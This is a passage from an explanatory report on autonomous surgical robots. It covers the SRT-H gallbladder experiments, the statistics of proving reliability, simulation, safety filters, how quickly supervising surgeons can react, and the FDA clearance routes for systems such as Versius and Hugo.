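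About 5,200 of the demonstrations were recoveries, in which the assistants deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place, then recorded how to get back and finish the step. Without such examples, a policy that drifts a few millimeters off course reaches a position missing from its training data, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

SRT-H has an upper and a lower policy. Every three seconds, the upper policy examines the last five pictures from the main camera inside the body and issues an instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". If it flags an error, it issues a correction instead, such as an instruction to move one gripper closer to the camera. The lower policy receives the instruction, plus pictures from the main camera and two small cameras on the instruments, and produces roughly the next two seconds of movement. Because the instructions are in words,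 a surgeon can see what the robot is about to do and override it by voice or touchscreen.

### What it did on eight gallbladders

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which were in its training data. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. Videos on the team's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), show it missing the gallbladder with its grasper, overshooting a tube with the clip applier, and once aiming the applier at both tubes together. In each case the upper policy detected the error and sent a correction.

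*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a technical summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the upper policy named the next step correctly 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed every time because it looked again three seconds later and, on a dead organ, could retry after a mistake. If it tore an artery in a live patient, it might not get another try.

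The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. For this comparison, the team altered the instruments so that they made the same movements without clipping or cutting, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same organs.

People did much of the work. When preparing the training organs, they cleared away the tissue around the two tubes, a stage at which a surgeon in a real operation works out which tube is which. During the tests, they reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. In the training set-up, another robot arm held the organ almost upright above a supporting rack, and a clamp kept the bile in. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because the artery branched or crossed the duct. If the eight test organs were selected the same way, the study provides no evidence of how the robot handles such anatomy,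 which surgeons do meet in patients.

The tests involved no bleeding, breathing movements or fogging of the lens. The robot did cope when the team ran it with red dye in view, which suggests that a blood-colored background does not confuse it, but SRT-H had no training in stopping a bleed. The cameras on its instruments are also too bulky to fit through keyhole ports.

ZME Science quotes Axel Krieger, who led the work, calling it "really a full procedure". The paper's phrase, "step-level autonomy", is more accurate, because the robot did not expose the tubes or separate the gallbladder from the liver. SRT-H follows the same 17 steps every time, so it does not reach level 4 on the scale of Lee and colleagues, where a robot selects the best plan for the patient. ZME Science nevertheless puts it at level 4.

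### Live animals

Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, a Chinese manufacturer, announced the most ambitious animal test so far. On December 24, 2025, its Toumai robot operated on the bile duct of a 30 kg pig under the control of an AI model called Neuron. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* repeats the company's description. But tech360.tv reports the company's own figure that the robot did 88% of the surgical steps on its own, which is hard to reconcile with that headline. The other 12% could be clip changes or rescues, and the difference matters a great deal. The account comes from a company statement about one animal.

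The Chinese University of Hong Kong reported a live-animal test in August 2025. Its system pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. Surgeons do these separate tasks many times a day, but the system did not perform a whole operation. The university's engineers trained the control policy by trial and error in a simulator, then used it on the real robot without retraining.

*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes learned software that did a less dangerous job, steering the camera, throughout complete soft-tissue operations in vivo. The picture was consistently better than with a human assistant, and the reported workload was lower. Camera work is a sensible place to begin because a badly aimed camera is a nuisance that the surgeon can see at once.

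*US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* (Shi, 2026) reports that surgeons remotely controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from two pigs. The study, which made the news in July 2026, therefore does not belong with research on robots that have learned to operate. A team at the University of California San Diego adapted the G1, a commercial humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, to hold ordinary keyhole instruments. In one operation a humanoid worked beside a human surgeon, and in the other a remote surgeon controlled two humanoids. The American College of Surgeons notes that the work was slower than standard robotic surgery and that the robots needed occasional recalibration.

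A dedicated surgical robot mechanically keeps the instrument pivoting at the incision, while a humanoid has to estimate the pivot point from camera images. 凤凰网's *全球首例！00后华人发Nature，宇树机器人完成活体手术* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study of a humanoid, gives an error of about 1.3 mm on straight lines, close to that of a dedicated robot, but 10.4 mm on complex curves. The study tested whether a general-purpose body can hold surgical tools, so it offers no evidence about machines that choose their own movements.

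### More data from more places

Twenty hours of recordings from one robot is very little by the standards of modern AI. Hospitals have vast amounts of surgical video, but the large public collections that Hansen and colleagues list do not record the position of the robot's arms, so a policy cannot copy the movements directly. Two papers from August 2026 address this shortage. *SurgVIL* (2026) trains robots to imitate surgery from openly available videos. *Surgical WAM* (2026) uses a "world-action model", which predicts what the camera will show as well as how to move. This is meant to let the robot learn from fewer demonstrations.

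Pooling data should also make policies less dependent on the site where they were trained. Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, warn that image-recognition models trained at a single site may perform worse at another hospital or with another camera. Even with varied training data, developers have to test the model at a site that supplied none of that data.

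Laboratories also tend to choose their own tasks, which makes their success rates hard to compare. *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026) offers eight shared tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easiest level has only one object to handle. The middle level adds distracting objects, so the robot has to follow the instruction to find the right one, and the hardest level requires several steps in order. A shared test like this can rank policies, but it cannot show that the best one is safe enough for a patient, because that depends on rare failures.

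### How much eight successes prove

At the usual 95% confidence, SRT-H's eight successes in eight operations show only that its true success rate is above about 69%. If a robot succeeds in each operation with probability *p*, and the operations are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.69 and *n* = 8, that is about 0.05, so a robot that fails almost a third of the time would get a perfect score in about one of every 20 such experiments.

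| Operations in a row without a failure | Success rate is above (95% confidence) | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 8 | 69% | 31% |
| 59 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 299 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 1,497 | 99.8% | 1 in 500 |

If a large number of operations are completed without a complication, dividing 3 by that number gives a quick estimate of the highest complication rate that is still plausible. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 such operations, since 3/1,500 is 1/500.

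Counting steps instead of operations gives the same minimum success rate for a whole operation, 0.69. SRT-H completed 8 × 17 = 136 steps without a final failure, which shows that each step succeeds at least 97.8% of the time. An operation succeeds only if all 17 steps do, and 0.978 to the 17th power is 0.69. The more steps an operation has, the more reliable each one must be. To fail in fewer than 1 operation in 500, a robot performing 17 steps must fail in no more than about 1 step in 8,500.

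A robot also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true complication rate were 1 in 1,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 operations without a complication. For an 80% chance, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 6,700. Testers can allow for one complication, but then they need about 2,400 operations to support the same claim.

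The formula assumes that the test cases resemble future patients. Healthy pig organs prepared in one laboratory do not, so even tests on 1,500 of them would not show how the robot would perform on an inflamed human gallbladder. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever developers retrain the policy. Nobody is going to operate on 1,500 live pigs for each version, and Saeidi and colleagues used only five, partly for ethical reasons.

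### Simulation

A simulator can run 1,500 operations without harming anything. It typically models tissue as a mesh of small pieces, calculates how each piece stretches when an instrument pulls on it, and draws what the camera would see. The robot's policy receives this picture and sends back movements, as it would in a real operation. Testers can also create cases that rarely occur in real experiments, such as an artery that crosses the duct, a sudden bleed or a camera that fails halfway through a cut.

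Tests in simulation are limited because simulated tissue doesn't behave exactly like real tissue. Of the 220 studies in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, only seven tested the same task both in simulation and in reality. Success rates in reality ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. Average position errors, where researchers compared them, differed by no more than 0.61 mm. A task can evidently fail even when the instrument reaches nearly the right place, perhaps because real tissue reacts differently when the instrument gets there. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes an earlier experiment in which a policy learned to stretch and cut soft material in simulation. When the policy controlled a real robot, the robot sometimes got tangled and pulled the material out of shape.

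Developers try to close the gap by randomly varying the simulator's stiffness, lighting and texture between training runs, so that real tissue amounts to one more variation. This can work well. Pescio and colleagues cite a blood-suction policy that was trained in a fluid simulator and then cleared meaningful volumes in physical set-ups, and the Hong Kong policy worked in a live animal. However, the method covers only the properties that developers thought to vary.

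Trial-and-error training, which gives the policy a numerical reward for success, can also reward behavior that no surgeon would accept. For example, the policy may learn to pull tissue harder than real tissue could bear because the simulator does not model tearing. A test in the same simulator would count this as a success, so testers should at least use a different one.

Simulation is therefore a very good way to find faults but provides poor evidence that few remain. Suppose a policy completes 1,500 simulated operations without a complication, and careful experiments show that real success rates are only 2 percentage points lower than simulated ones. That gap would allow 1 failure in 50 operations, ten times the limit of 1 in 500.

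### Spotting an unfamiliar scene

No training set will contain every patient. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, point out that even routine operations turn up unexpected findings, natural variations in anatomy and changes from earlier surgery. A robot would be safer if it could recognize an unfamiliar scene and ask for help. SRT-H's developers are exploring a similar idea, which is to estimate how uncertain the policy is.

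One common method compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images. If the distance exceeds a chosen limit, the robot stops and calls the surgeon. Another method trains several copies of the policy from different random starting points and compares their outputs, which tend to be similar for scenes like those in training and to differ for others.

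The detector's threshold is difficult to set. If the detector checks the scene every three seconds, it makes 400 checks in a 20-minute task. If 1% of those checks raise a false alarm, it would interrupt the surgeon four times on average. Raising the threshold would reduce the interruptions, but the detector would miss more of the scenes that matter. The red-dye test shows why false alarms are hard to separate from those scenes, since SRT-H performed well even though the picture was new to it.

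Missing a real error is more dangerous. In gallbladder surgery, surgeons fear mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cutting it. On camera, the main bile duct can look like an ordinary tube in an ordinary place, in which case a detector of unusual images would not flag it. Copies of the policy trained on the same 34 gallbladders could also all select the same wrong tube. Even when the detector does raise an alarm, it helps only if the surgeon can take over in time.

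### A filter that can overrule the policy

Engineers can put a small program called a filter between the policy and the motors instead of trying to make the policy itself safe. The filter checks every command and changes any that would break a rule. It is short enough for engineers to analyze mathematically, which they cannot do with the policy.

The usual rule is a control barrier condition. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then allows only movements for which

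d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number the engineers choose. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall ever more slowly, so if the robot starts in safety, *h* never drops below zero.

Take a no-go zone around an artery. Let *p* be the position of the instrument's tip, *c* the nearest point on the artery's center line, *r* the artery's radius and *m* an extra margin. Then

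*h* = |*p* − *c*| − *r* − *m*,

which is the distance from the tip to the edge of the zone. If the artery is still, the condition limits the speed at which the tip may approach to α*h*. With α = 2 per second, the tip may approach at 20 mm/s when it is 10 mm from the zone, at 2 mm/s when it is 1 mm away, and not at all at the edge. The filter picks the permitted movement closest to the one the policy asked for. In practice it trims the part of the movement that heads toward the artery and leaves the sideways part alone.

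This guarantee depends on the accuracy of *c*, which the robot has to estimate from camera images. Suppose the estimate is typically off by 1 mm (one standard deviation) along the line toward the tool, and the errors follow a bell curve. A margin of 3 mm would then be too small about once in 740 times. If the tool went to the edge of the zone around two vessels in each operation, the chance of touching one would be about 1 in 370, already worse than 1 in 500.

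Breathing makes the zone larger. In STAR's phantom tests the tissue moved 3 mm to either side, 14 times a minute. If that motion is smooth, its peak speed is about 4.4 mm/s. The filter has to subtract this from the permitted approach speed in case the artery is moving toward the tool, which leaves α*h* − 4.4 mm/s. The tip now has to stop where *h* is 2.2 mm, or 5.2 mm from the artery wall once the 3 mm margin is included. The cystic duct often lies closer to the artery than that, so a filter strict enough to protect the artery could prevent the robot from clipping the duct. Sewing or clipping only in the pause between breaths, as STAR did, would remove the extra 2.2 mm.

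Real errors may well be larger than 1 mm. When STAR missed a stitch in live pigs, the operator had to shift the tool by 3.9 mm on average and once by more than 8 mm. The bell curve also does not cover the worst case, in which the vision software labels the wrong tube as the artery and the filter would protect that tube instead.

In SRT-H's task, the robot must eventually clip and cut the artery, so something has to switch the no-go zone off at the right moment. If the upper policy does it, the filter no longer protects against that policy's mistakes. A surgeon could do it instead, but would have to give approval for each vessel. The filter also guards only against the dangers that engineers have written down, and a rule about distance does not stop the grasper from pulling too hard. If several zones are close together, the robot may have no permitted movement left and have to stop, which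 can itself be harmful.

Few researchers have tried any of this in surgery. According to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, fewer than 3% of applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation in line with regulations. Yet a filter leaves less to test. The distance rule holds whatever the policy does, so testers can concentrate on how accurately the software locates the artery. They can measure that without a robot touching anyone, using recordings of ordinary human operations in which specialists have marked the artery's true position. They would still have to count patients rather than frames, since 10,000 frames from ten operations show only ten people's arteries.

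## Can a supervising surgeon catch the machine's mistakes in time?

The main protection against mistakes by robots at levels 2 and 3 is a surgeon who checks the plan beforehand and watches the robot carry it out. Nagy and Haidegger write that at level 2 the surgeon has to both recognize and deal with adverse events. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*, a review, describes the same arrangement for the bone mill Robodoc, where the surgeon has to press the emergency stop if something unexpected happens.

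Whether a surgeon can catch a mistake in time depends on the kind of mistake. Surgeons can take as long as they need to check a plan for errors before approving it. An error in registration, the step that aligns the plan with the patient's body, is harder to catch because the monitor shows the tool exactly in its planned position. The surgeon can see the error only by looking at the exposed bone. A sudden wrong movement is easy to see, but the surgeon has very little time to stop it.

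### The steps of a rescue

To prevent an injury, the surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and stop the robot or take over. If the tool has already damaged tissue, somebody also has to repair the tissue.

Surgeons can react very quickly to an event they expect and can feel. Yamanouchi, Takano and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a surgical drill with a haptic interface in spine surgery*, had three spine surgeons drill through pig vertebrae and pull back when the drill broke through. Over nine attempts they took 0.226 seconds on average (range 0.10 to 0.76). In that time the drill went 3.5 mm too far, because the bone had suddenly stopped resisting the surgeon's push. When the drill detected the breakthrough automatically, it took 0.015 seconds and overshot by 0.11 mm. Pushing harder increases the overshoot. *Cobotic drilling assistant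 for orthopedic surgery using Gaussian process-based breakthrough detection* cites measurements in which experienced surgeons overshot by 5.1 mm with sharp drill bits and 21.1 mm with blunt ones.

A supervising surgeon who isn't holding the drill has to spot the fault by eye, which probably takes longer. But a robot that advances at a fixed speed does not jump forward when the bone gives way. At 1 mm/s, it moves only about 0.2 mm during a delay of 0.226 seconds.

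People take longer to understand and decide when an event surprises them. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated cars in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. Few such figures exist for surgery because, according to Nagy and Haidegger, studies of surgical automation rarely test handovers.

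The robot then takes time to stop. *Robotic assistance for skull base biopsy* describes a needle robot whose emergency switch stops it within 0.5 seconds.

Repairing a mistake takes much longer. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) simulated a cardiac arrest on a mannequin with six experienced operating teams. The teams took an average of 20.8 seconds to remove the da Vinci robot from the patient and 41.0 seconds to remove the Hugo. If an artery were bleeding at an assumed 10 ml a second, the patient would lose about 200 ml of blood during the shorter delay and 400 ml during the longer one. The surgeon might then still have to open the abdomen to reach the wound.

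### A worked example

Suppose a robot milling bone continues past the planned depth toward a nerve 3 mm away, and the tool will injure the nerve on contact. Assume that the fault is visible or sets off an alarm as soon as it begins, and that the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, like the biopsy robot. Assume also that the tool moves at full speed for that whole half second, which slightly overstates how far it travels.

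| Supervisor | Time to react | Total with stopping | Travel at 1 mm/s | Travel at 10 mm/s | Highest speed that spares the nerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects this fault, finger on the button | 0.23 s (Yamanouchi and colleagues) | 0.73 s | 0.7 mm | 7.3 mm | 4.1 mm/s |
| Watching, but surprised | 1.5 s (assumed) | 2.0 s | 2.0 mm | 20 mm | 1.5 mm/s |
| Looking away until an alarm sounds | 2.7 s (Levendovics and colleagues) | 3.2 s | 3.2 mm | 32 mm | 0.9 mm/s |

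At 1 mm/s, a surgeon who is watching can stop the tool before it reaches the nerve, but one who is looking away stops it slightly too late. At 10 mm/s, the tool reaches the nerve in 0.3 seconds, too soon for any of the three to stop it. Even the automatic detector would fail with this robot, because detection takes 0.015 seconds and stopping takes another half a second. In that time the tool travels about 5 mm, and the nerve is only 3 mm away. A fast tool near a nerve therefore needs both automatic detection and much quicker brakes.

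The reaction times are the weakest part of the calculation. The first comes from surgeons who had their hands on the drill and knew what to expect, so it is optimistic for a supervisor. The third comes from people steering a simulated car. For a surgeon supervising from another city, the latency of the connection would add to the delay.

### Experiments on takeover and attention

For the car experiment, Levendovics and colleagues fitted a da Vinci console with a steering wheel and connected it to a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers, none described as surgeons, typed a text message with their heads outside the console while the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded and the car handed control to the driver. In half of the scenarios a pedestrian had stepped into the road three seconds ahead, and in the other half the alarm was false.

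Drivers had three seconds of warning. On average, they took 2.7 seconds to touch the controls when they avoided a collision and 2.8 seconds when they did not, which left almost no time to brake or steer. Many drivers crashed, usually into the curb. Reaction time was not significantly related to crashing. Drivers who answered more questions about the scene correctly crashed less often in the last two of the four scenarios, but the link was not statistically significant overall. The researchers conclude that understanding the situation matters more than reacting fast. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the study had only 15 participants and tested their understanding with a questionnaire that included the color of the pedestrian's pants.

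These results apply only partly to surgery. A surgeon beside a bone mill is supposed to be watching, knows the anatomy and has a stop button, which is simpler to use than a steering wheel. But the drivers were alerted by an alarm, and a robot with a bad registration may not raise one.

Experience may not make people intervene sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study outside surgery, people supervised a robot that could get stuck on obstacles. Novices stepped in early, while experts waited until the robot met an obstacle but then guided it out more effectively. Waiting is sensible when contact is harmless, but a surgical robot could hit a nerve.

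Most surgical studies have not measured whether a supervising surgeon can catch a machine's mistakes in time. Those listed in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of robotic assistants, mainly measure completion time and workload, typically in simulation or on phantoms. *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) is more relevant because it tested distracted participants. They drilled a 3 cm hole in artificial bone while a screen distracted them with mental arithmetic for 20 seconds. They did this under full robot control, under full human control, and with software that divided control according to their visual attention. The same set-up could measure how long a distracted surgeon takes to notice a planted fault.

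There is more evidence about what surgeons miss at a console, although it concerns telemanipulators. The surgeon typically sits 2 to 5 meters from the patient, and *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* warns that a surgeon with such a narrow view may notice later that the patient is deteriorating. In *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, a survey of 152 surgeons and trainees in 35 countries, 32% agreed that robotic surgery had made them less aware of their surroundings than keyhole surgery did. Those with more robotic experience were less likely to agree. The bedside team cannot always compensate. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* notes that assistants can become disengaged when the surgeon controls more of the instruments and they have less to do.

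### Where supervision works

Supervision works better if the robot moves slowly and stops by itself at places where the surgeon has something definite to check. *Unleashing the Potential* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such a design in four patients with a bulge in the abdominal aorta. The robot pushed a stent graft, a fabric tube on a metal frame, through the blood vessels to the bulge. It moved at 10 mm/s, slowing to 1 mm/s near the bulge. After each step it waited for the surgeon to press a confirm button. It also stopped and handed over control if it met more than 2 newtons of resistance.

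All four procedures succeeded without major complications. However, four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, and none of the patients had difficult anatomy at the neck of the bulge. The surgeon also did some of the work by hand, including threading a wire into the second leg of the graft. The study does support the way work was divided between the robot and the surgeon. The robot moved fast only where it had room, and the force limit worked without anyone having to pay attention. The surgeon made the checks while the robot was stationary, so taking time to understand and decide only made the operation longer.

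A distance limit can also reduce the harm from a mistake that everyone misses. In *Force-sensing drill-through detection and automatic stopping in a porcine distal humerus model*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a robot that drills wires through bone and stops when the resistance drops. If it fails to detect the drop, it still stops 5 mm past the measured length of the path, or when a time limit runs out. In ten pairs of holes in pig bone, the robot overshot by 0.87 mm on average and a senior surgeon by 6.60 mm. Only one surgeon took part, but the difference is large and fits the spine results.

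Robots can also ask for help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a person who has to decide when to intervene must watch constantly and predict what the robot will do next. The researchers instead had a research version of da Vinci request help when its policy was uncertain, and they tried this with real human interventions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, recommend that a robot slow down, stop or hand back control as uncertainty rises. Slowing down first is a good idea because it gives the surgeon time to look before having to act. These methods don't help when the policy is wrong but its measured uncertainty is low.

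How much help the robot needs also depends on who is operating. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports two operations with an autonomous camera system. A surgeon with 27 years' experience never had to correct the view by hand, while one with five years' experience did so four times. One operation each is weak evidence, but it suggests that a robot trained on expert habits may need more supervision when the surgeon is less experienced, and therefore less practiced at supervising.

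### Over-reliance and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a 2026 review, argues that time pressure and precise-looking numbers make it worse, and that surgeons who keep accepting recommendations may gradually start confirming them instead of reasoning for themselves. At level 3, this bias can weaken the surgeon's review of the plan as well as their monitoring of the operation. If the software's first 200 plans were good, a surgeon may well check the next one less carefully.

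The review describes this as a risk but does not measure how often it happens in surgery. Evidence from driving is stronger. Levendovics and colleagues cite studies in which people monitored poorly during long periods of inactivity and trusted the automation too much, as well as an analysis that partly blamed a fatal 2016 Tesla crash on inadequate awareness. A robot's cut is much shorter than a long drive, which should help surgeons stay alert, but they too may come to trust a machine that almost never fails.

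Surgeons also get out of practice when failures are rare. If a robot fails in one operation in 500, a surgeon who uses it 100 times a year will face a failure about once every five years, and may have done few operations by hand in between. Nagy and Haidegger warn that this loss of skill could endanger patients when the robot fails. The cardiac surgery review acknowledges that decision support can also prevent omissions, and sensibly proposes testing whether trainees still perform well after the guidance is switched off.

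Patients interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* also raised the danger of surgeons relying too much on the robot. All of them expected the surgeon to be in the room even if the robot did the operating.

### Testing the robot with its users

IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering, requires manufacturers to study how people could misuse a device by mistake. The manufacturer first describes the users and the setting. The users of a surgical robot include the bedside assistant and the circulating nurse as well as the surgeon, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. The manufacturer then identifies the tasks in which an error, such as approving a plan for the wrong knee, could injure someone.

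In formative tests during development, users try out prototypes so that designers can find and fix confusing controls. In the final, summative test, representative users carry out the dangerous tasks on the finished design. The testers record errors and close calls and ask what caused them, but the standard sets no pass mark.

*MINARO DRS* describes a test in which ten people tried a robot for cutting away the back of a vertebra. Seven cut a test block to within the required 0.3 mm. The test also exposed an error. One participant started the mill before switching on the mode for guiding the arm by hand, and the mill pulled itself into the material and cut too deep. Designers could prevent this by keeping the mill from starting until that mode is on.

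Small tests miss rarer errors. If one user in 20 makes a certain mistake, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in a test with ten users. Testing supervision is harder still, because participants who expect a fault will watch more closely than a surgeon does during routine operations. A realistic test would need a long run of uneventful cuts before an unannounced failure.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA device guidance agenda* notes that in December 2022 the FDA published draft guidance on the usability evidence manufacturers should submit. MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to publish the final version in fiscal 2026 only if resources allowed.

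### Training and credentialing

Training can speed up a rescue, mostly by helping the team start sooner. Hübler and colleagues ran three rounds of the simulated cardiac arrests, the last one unannounced and three to five months after the others. The average time before chest compressions began fell from 58 to 32 seconds. Teams took 18.5 seconds to begin removing the robot in the first round and 7.2 in the third, but removing it became no faster. They had learned to announce the emergency and turn on the lights. Some of the gain may have come from repeating the same scenario.

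Other teams have practiced surgical emergencies. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* cites a program of 20 simulations that cut the time for an emergency conversion to open surgery by 55.2%. In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, instructors at an Ohio hospital imitated a torn vessel by pumping red fluid through a tube in a training torso. Participants completed one simulation, a review session and then a second simulation.

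In the United States, each hospital decides which of its surgeons may use a robot. Hospitals typically require the manufacturer's course, simulator practice and a number of operations supervised by an experienced colleague. These requirements test ordinary use reasonably well, but they are a poor test of how a surgeon responds when the robot fails. If the robot fails in one operation in 500, a surgeon who completes 20 supervised operations has about a 4% chance of having seen a failure. A hospital that wants to know how its surgeons would respond therefore has to stage a failure.

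## What must a manufacturer show before selling a surgical robot?

A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell a surgical robot to US hospitals. The amount of evidence required depends largely on what is already on the market. If the FDA has already allowed a similar robot, the manufacturer can rely on the similarity. Otherwise, it has to make a full case for the new robot. Either way, it doesn't have to show that patients do better with a robot than without one.

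### The three US routes

Since 1976, US law has divided medical devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and pacemakers in class III. In a 2015 notice, the FDA put robotically assisted surgical devices in class II, which means moderate risk. Most manufacturers of class II devices use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law.

For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer chooses a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on sale, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The FDA checks that both have the same intended use, then compares the technology. It accepts differences if they raise no new kind of safety question and the manufacturer has data showing the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Much of this data usually comes from bench tests of things like accuracy, force and electrical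 safety. The FDA can also ask for tests in animals or patients, but Lee and colleagues found clinical data in the submissions for only 19 of 49 robots.

A new type of device with no predicate automatically goes into class III, however mild its risks. If the risks are low or moderate, the manufacturer can get it out of class III through De Novo authorization. The manufacturer has to show that the benefits probably outweigh the risks, and that "special controls" can limit those risks. These are rules for that type of device, and they may include particular tests, warnings or a study after the device goes on sale. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and competitors can then use the device as a predicate.

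Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for high-risk devices. The manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, which nearly always requires a clinical trial. It must also describe how it makes the device, and the FDA usually inspects the factory. Later changes that affect safety or effectiveness need approval too. PMA also gives manufacturers more protection from lawsuits. The lasers that reshape the cornea went through PMA, but da Vinci and its competitors did not have to.

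### How a robot became an endoscope accessory

The FDA cleared the AESOP camera arm in 1993 as a moderate-risk device. That was reasonable for this machine because it held and moved the camera, a job an assistant had done by hand, and an assistant could take over if the arm failed.

Later robots stayed in the same class although they did much more. Da Vinci, which the FDA cleared for keyhole surgery in the abdomen in 2000, cuts and sews, and it can be used to remove a prostate. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a version of da Vinci SP, the model that works through a single incision, under regulation 876.1500, according to an agency record. A letter from the FDA (2026) about another product gives that regulation's title as "Endoscope And Accessories", which means viewing tubes and their attachments.

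Critics object that predicates form a chain. A second robot can reach the market by resembling the first, and a third by resembling the second, without anyone comparing the third with the first. In a hypothetical example, if each new robot's complication rate can be 2 percentage points above its predicate's without anyone noticing, the fifth robot could be 8 points worse than the first despite passing all four comparisons. Real drift is probably smaller, since designs tend to improve and the rate would have to rise at every step to reach that total. But a regulator who compares each robot only with its predicate would not see the drift.

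A new robot can be cleared by comparison with one authorised for different operations. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Versius Surgical System* created a category for robots with several separately positioned arms, which the agency calls "modular electromechanical surgical systems". In October 2024 the FDA authorised Versius, made by the British company CMR Surgical, for removing gallbladders in adults aged 22 and over. Fourteen months later the FDA (2025) cleared Medtronic's Hugo, with Versius as the predicate, for keyhole operations on the urinary tract and prostate. The agency accepted that the intended use was the same because both robots control instruments in keyhole surgery.

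The two machines also keep the instrument pivoting at the incision in different ways. On Versius, the user sets the pivot point in the software during a step called port training. If the user sets it wrongly, the arm could lever against the patient's tissue. Hugo avoids that error because its pivot is mechanically fixed, and the system calculates the pivot's position when the arm attaches to the port. However, Hugo depends more on correct attachment. The FDA lists this difference in one row of its public comparison table and judged the robots equivalent overall.

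Hugo may soon extend the chain. By June 2026, Medtronic had applied for 510(k) clearance to use it in gynecology and in general surgery, including hernia repair (Medtronic, 2026). The chain began with gallbladder surgery and could include surgery on the uterus within two years.

### Is the 510(k) route good enough?

The best-known criticism of the 510(k) process came in 2011 from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. It concluded that the process was not designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective, since many of the original predicates had never been reviewed for safety and effectiveness. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA disagreed and kept it.

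DePuy's ASR metal hip implant became the standard example of what can go wrong. It was cleared for sale in the US because of its similarity to a chain of dozens of earlier designs, with no clinical trial of the finished implant. Its metal surfaces shed particles into patients' tissue, and the company recalled it in 2010. No surgical robot has a comparable history, but regulators clear robots by the same reasoning, that each part of the design looks familiar.

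A recalled device can also remain a valid predicate, unless the FDA or a court has taken it off the market. In September 2023 the agency published three draft guidance documents on the 510(k) route, which Medtech Insight's *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents* describes as part of an effort to modernize it. One advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with known safety problems or design-related recalls. Following that advice would keep such devices out of a chain of predicates but would not shorten the chain.

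The case for the 510(k) route is strongest where changes are small. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253986*, an unofficial record of one clearance for Intuitive's force-feedback instruments, counts 198 other clearances for the company. The FDA cleared those instruments in 89 days. If each new grasper or software update had needed its own clinical trial, surgeons would have kept using older versions for years, some of them presumably worse.

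A familiar design also has a much larger record of use than any trial could provide. According to MedDeviceGuide, surgeons did more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 operations would probably have appeared about 31 times that year, whereas a trial with a few hundred patients would almost certainly miss it.

That argument is much weaker when a different company builds the new robot. Hugo does not share da Vinci's software, motors or joints, so da Vinci's record is weak evidence of how often Hugo will fail. The FDA seems to have at least partly accepted this. It sent Versius through the De Novo route instead of comparing it with da Vinci, and now requires manufacturers of robots in the new category to run a follow-up study after clearance.

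### Hugo, Versius Plus and Ottava

| Robot | Route and date | Authorized for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versius | De Novo, October 2024 | Gallbladder removal | New category |
| Hugo | 510(k), December 3, 2025 | Urologic keyhole surgery | Comparison with Versius, plus a trial |
| Versius Plus | 510(k), December 16, 2025 | Gallbladder removal | Update of Versius |
| Ottava | De Novo, July 2026 | Several abdominal operations | No predicate |

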